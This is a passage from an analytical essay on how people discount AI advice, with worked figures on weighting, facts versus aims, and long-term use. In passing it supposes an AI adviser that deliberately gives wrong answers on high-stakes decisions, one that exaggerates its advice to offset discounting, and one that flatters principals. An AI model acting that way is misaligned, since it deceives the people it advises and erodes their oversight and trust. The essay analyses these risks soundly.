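| Follows it in 45% of all disagreements | 77% |
| Always follows it | 86% |
| Always follows it on familiar questions and never on unfamiliar ones | 90% |

Always following the AI is better than following it at random, but a principal who can recognise unfamiliar questions does even better. Principals may face more unfamiliar questions than most people because routine ones rarely reach the top of an organisation.

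Despite this objection, partial adjustment still holds on average. People often ignore advice or adopt it whole, so some principals can rely on AI too much while most rely on it too little. The prediction about the best advisers is less secure. If fluency persuades people to adopt AI advice outright, they will lose little of an excellent adviser's value, and the largest losses will come from advisers that sound excellent but are not. The prediction about committees could reverse, as it did in the reoffending experiment. The prediction that people will consult AI for comfort still holds, because a fluent adviser can supply convincing reasons for whatever the principal already wants to do.

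### Discounting as protection

A low weight on advice limits the harm that a biased adviser can do. If an AI's estimates are 10 units too high and a principal gives them a weight of 0.39, the bias moves the decision by 3.9 units. This limit matters if companies shade their AI's advice, as Goldhaber worries, because a principal may be unable to detect the bias.

The weight that provides this protection also limits how much an accurate adviser can help. Suppose the principal's error variance is 9 and the adviser's is 1, with independent errors. Adopting the advice completely gives a smaller average squared error than giving it a weight of 0.39 until the adviser's bias reaches about 1.7 units. Beyond that threshold, which is a little over half of the principal's typical error, discounting is better.

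In yes-or-no decisions, the danger is an adviser that is usually right but deliberately gives the wrong answer when it matters most. A principal who always follows the adviser will then be wrong, while one who follows it in 45% of disagreements will still be right 39% of the time. If all decisions mattered equally, discounting would be the better policy only if the adviser sabotaged more than a quarter of them, which would bring its overall accuracy below the principal's 70%. But a single false answer about whether to release a dangerous system could outweigh years of good advice on budgets.

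Discounting is still a crude defence against biased advice. Someone who moves 39% of the way towards an AI's estimate, then asks again and moves 39% of the remaining distance, has absorbed 6.3 units of a 10-unit bias. After five rounds, the figure is 9.2. An adviser that expects a weight of 0.39 can also exaggerate, shifting its advice by about 26 units to move a decision by 10. In experiments, people gave distant advice somewhat less weight but still moved further towards it than towards closer advice.

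A shared bias is also worse than an individual one. If a thousand principals consult the same AI, their own errors partly cancel out across all their decisions, but the 3.9 units of bias that each takes from the AI do not, because they all go in the same direction.

The five predictions still describe how principals are likely to behave, but partial adjustment may not be a mistake. It is a mistake if the adviser is both accurate and honest, and a good record on routine questions is mainly evidence of accuracy. Researchers expect powerful principals to discount advice more heavily, which might even be useful, since a dishonest adviser would have the most reason to mislead them.

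### Facts and aims

Most of the evidence on discounting comes from questions with a right answer. Many instructions depend on what the principal wants, and there may be no right answer about what to want. Suppose a mayor is deciding whether to close a road to cars. An AI can estimate how many accidents this would prevent and how much longer journeys would take. The mayor also has to decide how many minutes of delay are worth accepting to prevent one accident, and giving the AI's view on that a weight of 0 would not be an error.

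In Maier and colleagues' donation experiment, where there was no right answer, the AI suggested an amount in 64% of conversations, compared with 33% for human advisers, and gave reasons for its recommendations far more often. Yet the amount people had planned to give strongly predicted the amount they gave. The AI also suggested much less in conversation than when asked directly, so it may be hard to say what its independent advice on a question of value is, let alone how much weight it should get.

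The objection removes the prediction that people lose the most accuracy when they discount the best advisers, because accuracy requires a true value. Partial adjustment, and any extra resistance from powerful people and committees, may still occur, but they are no longer faults. A committee run by elected members should perhaps resist an outside adviser's view of what its aims should be. Consulting for comfort becomes a greater concern, since no later result can show that an adviser merely told the principal what he or she wanted to hear.

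Few decisions are only about aims, though. The mayor still needs the accident figures, and if they are wrong, the city may close the road without getting the benefit it expected. The argument for using advisers is strongest on factual questions. A mayor who trusts the AI equally on facts and aims will either underuse its estimates or let it choose the city's priorities.

### Long experience with one adviser

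A principal might consult the same AI thousands of times over several years, whereas most experiments last less than an hour. In theory, the principal should soon learn that an adviser is much better than they are. In the yes-or-no example, the two disagree ten times in about 31 questions. The adviser has a 91% chance of being right in at least eight of those disagreements, while an adviser no better than the principal would have about a 5% chance.

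People do not seem to learn this efficiently. Zonca and colleagues report that participants' behaviour in the seven-adviser experiment settled towards the end of the first third of each block of trials. Participants still discounted even the most accurate adviser despite constant feedback, so more trials of the same kind might have changed little. But they worked with each adviser only briefly, one after another, so the experiment can't rule out that trust grows over months of working with one system.

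Principals often lack the feedback that those participants had. A government that rejects an AI's advice and raises a tax sees what happens after the increase, but not what would have happened without it. Routine forecasts, such as next month's hospital admissions, give better evidence of the AI's accuracy because the principal can check them whatever they decided. Even so, a good record on those forecasts may not carry over to rare decisions or to the next version of the AI.

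Experience with feedback could therefore weaken the first two predictions for routine factual questions, where principals can learn that the AI is better and start to follow it closely. It would weaken them less for rare, high-stakes instructions. Its effect on powerful principals and committees is uncertain, since neither worked with one adviser for long in the experiments. Without feedback, experience may make comfort-seeking worse, because a principal who has used an agreeable AI for years will remember many times when it confirmed a decision and few when anyone proved it wrong.
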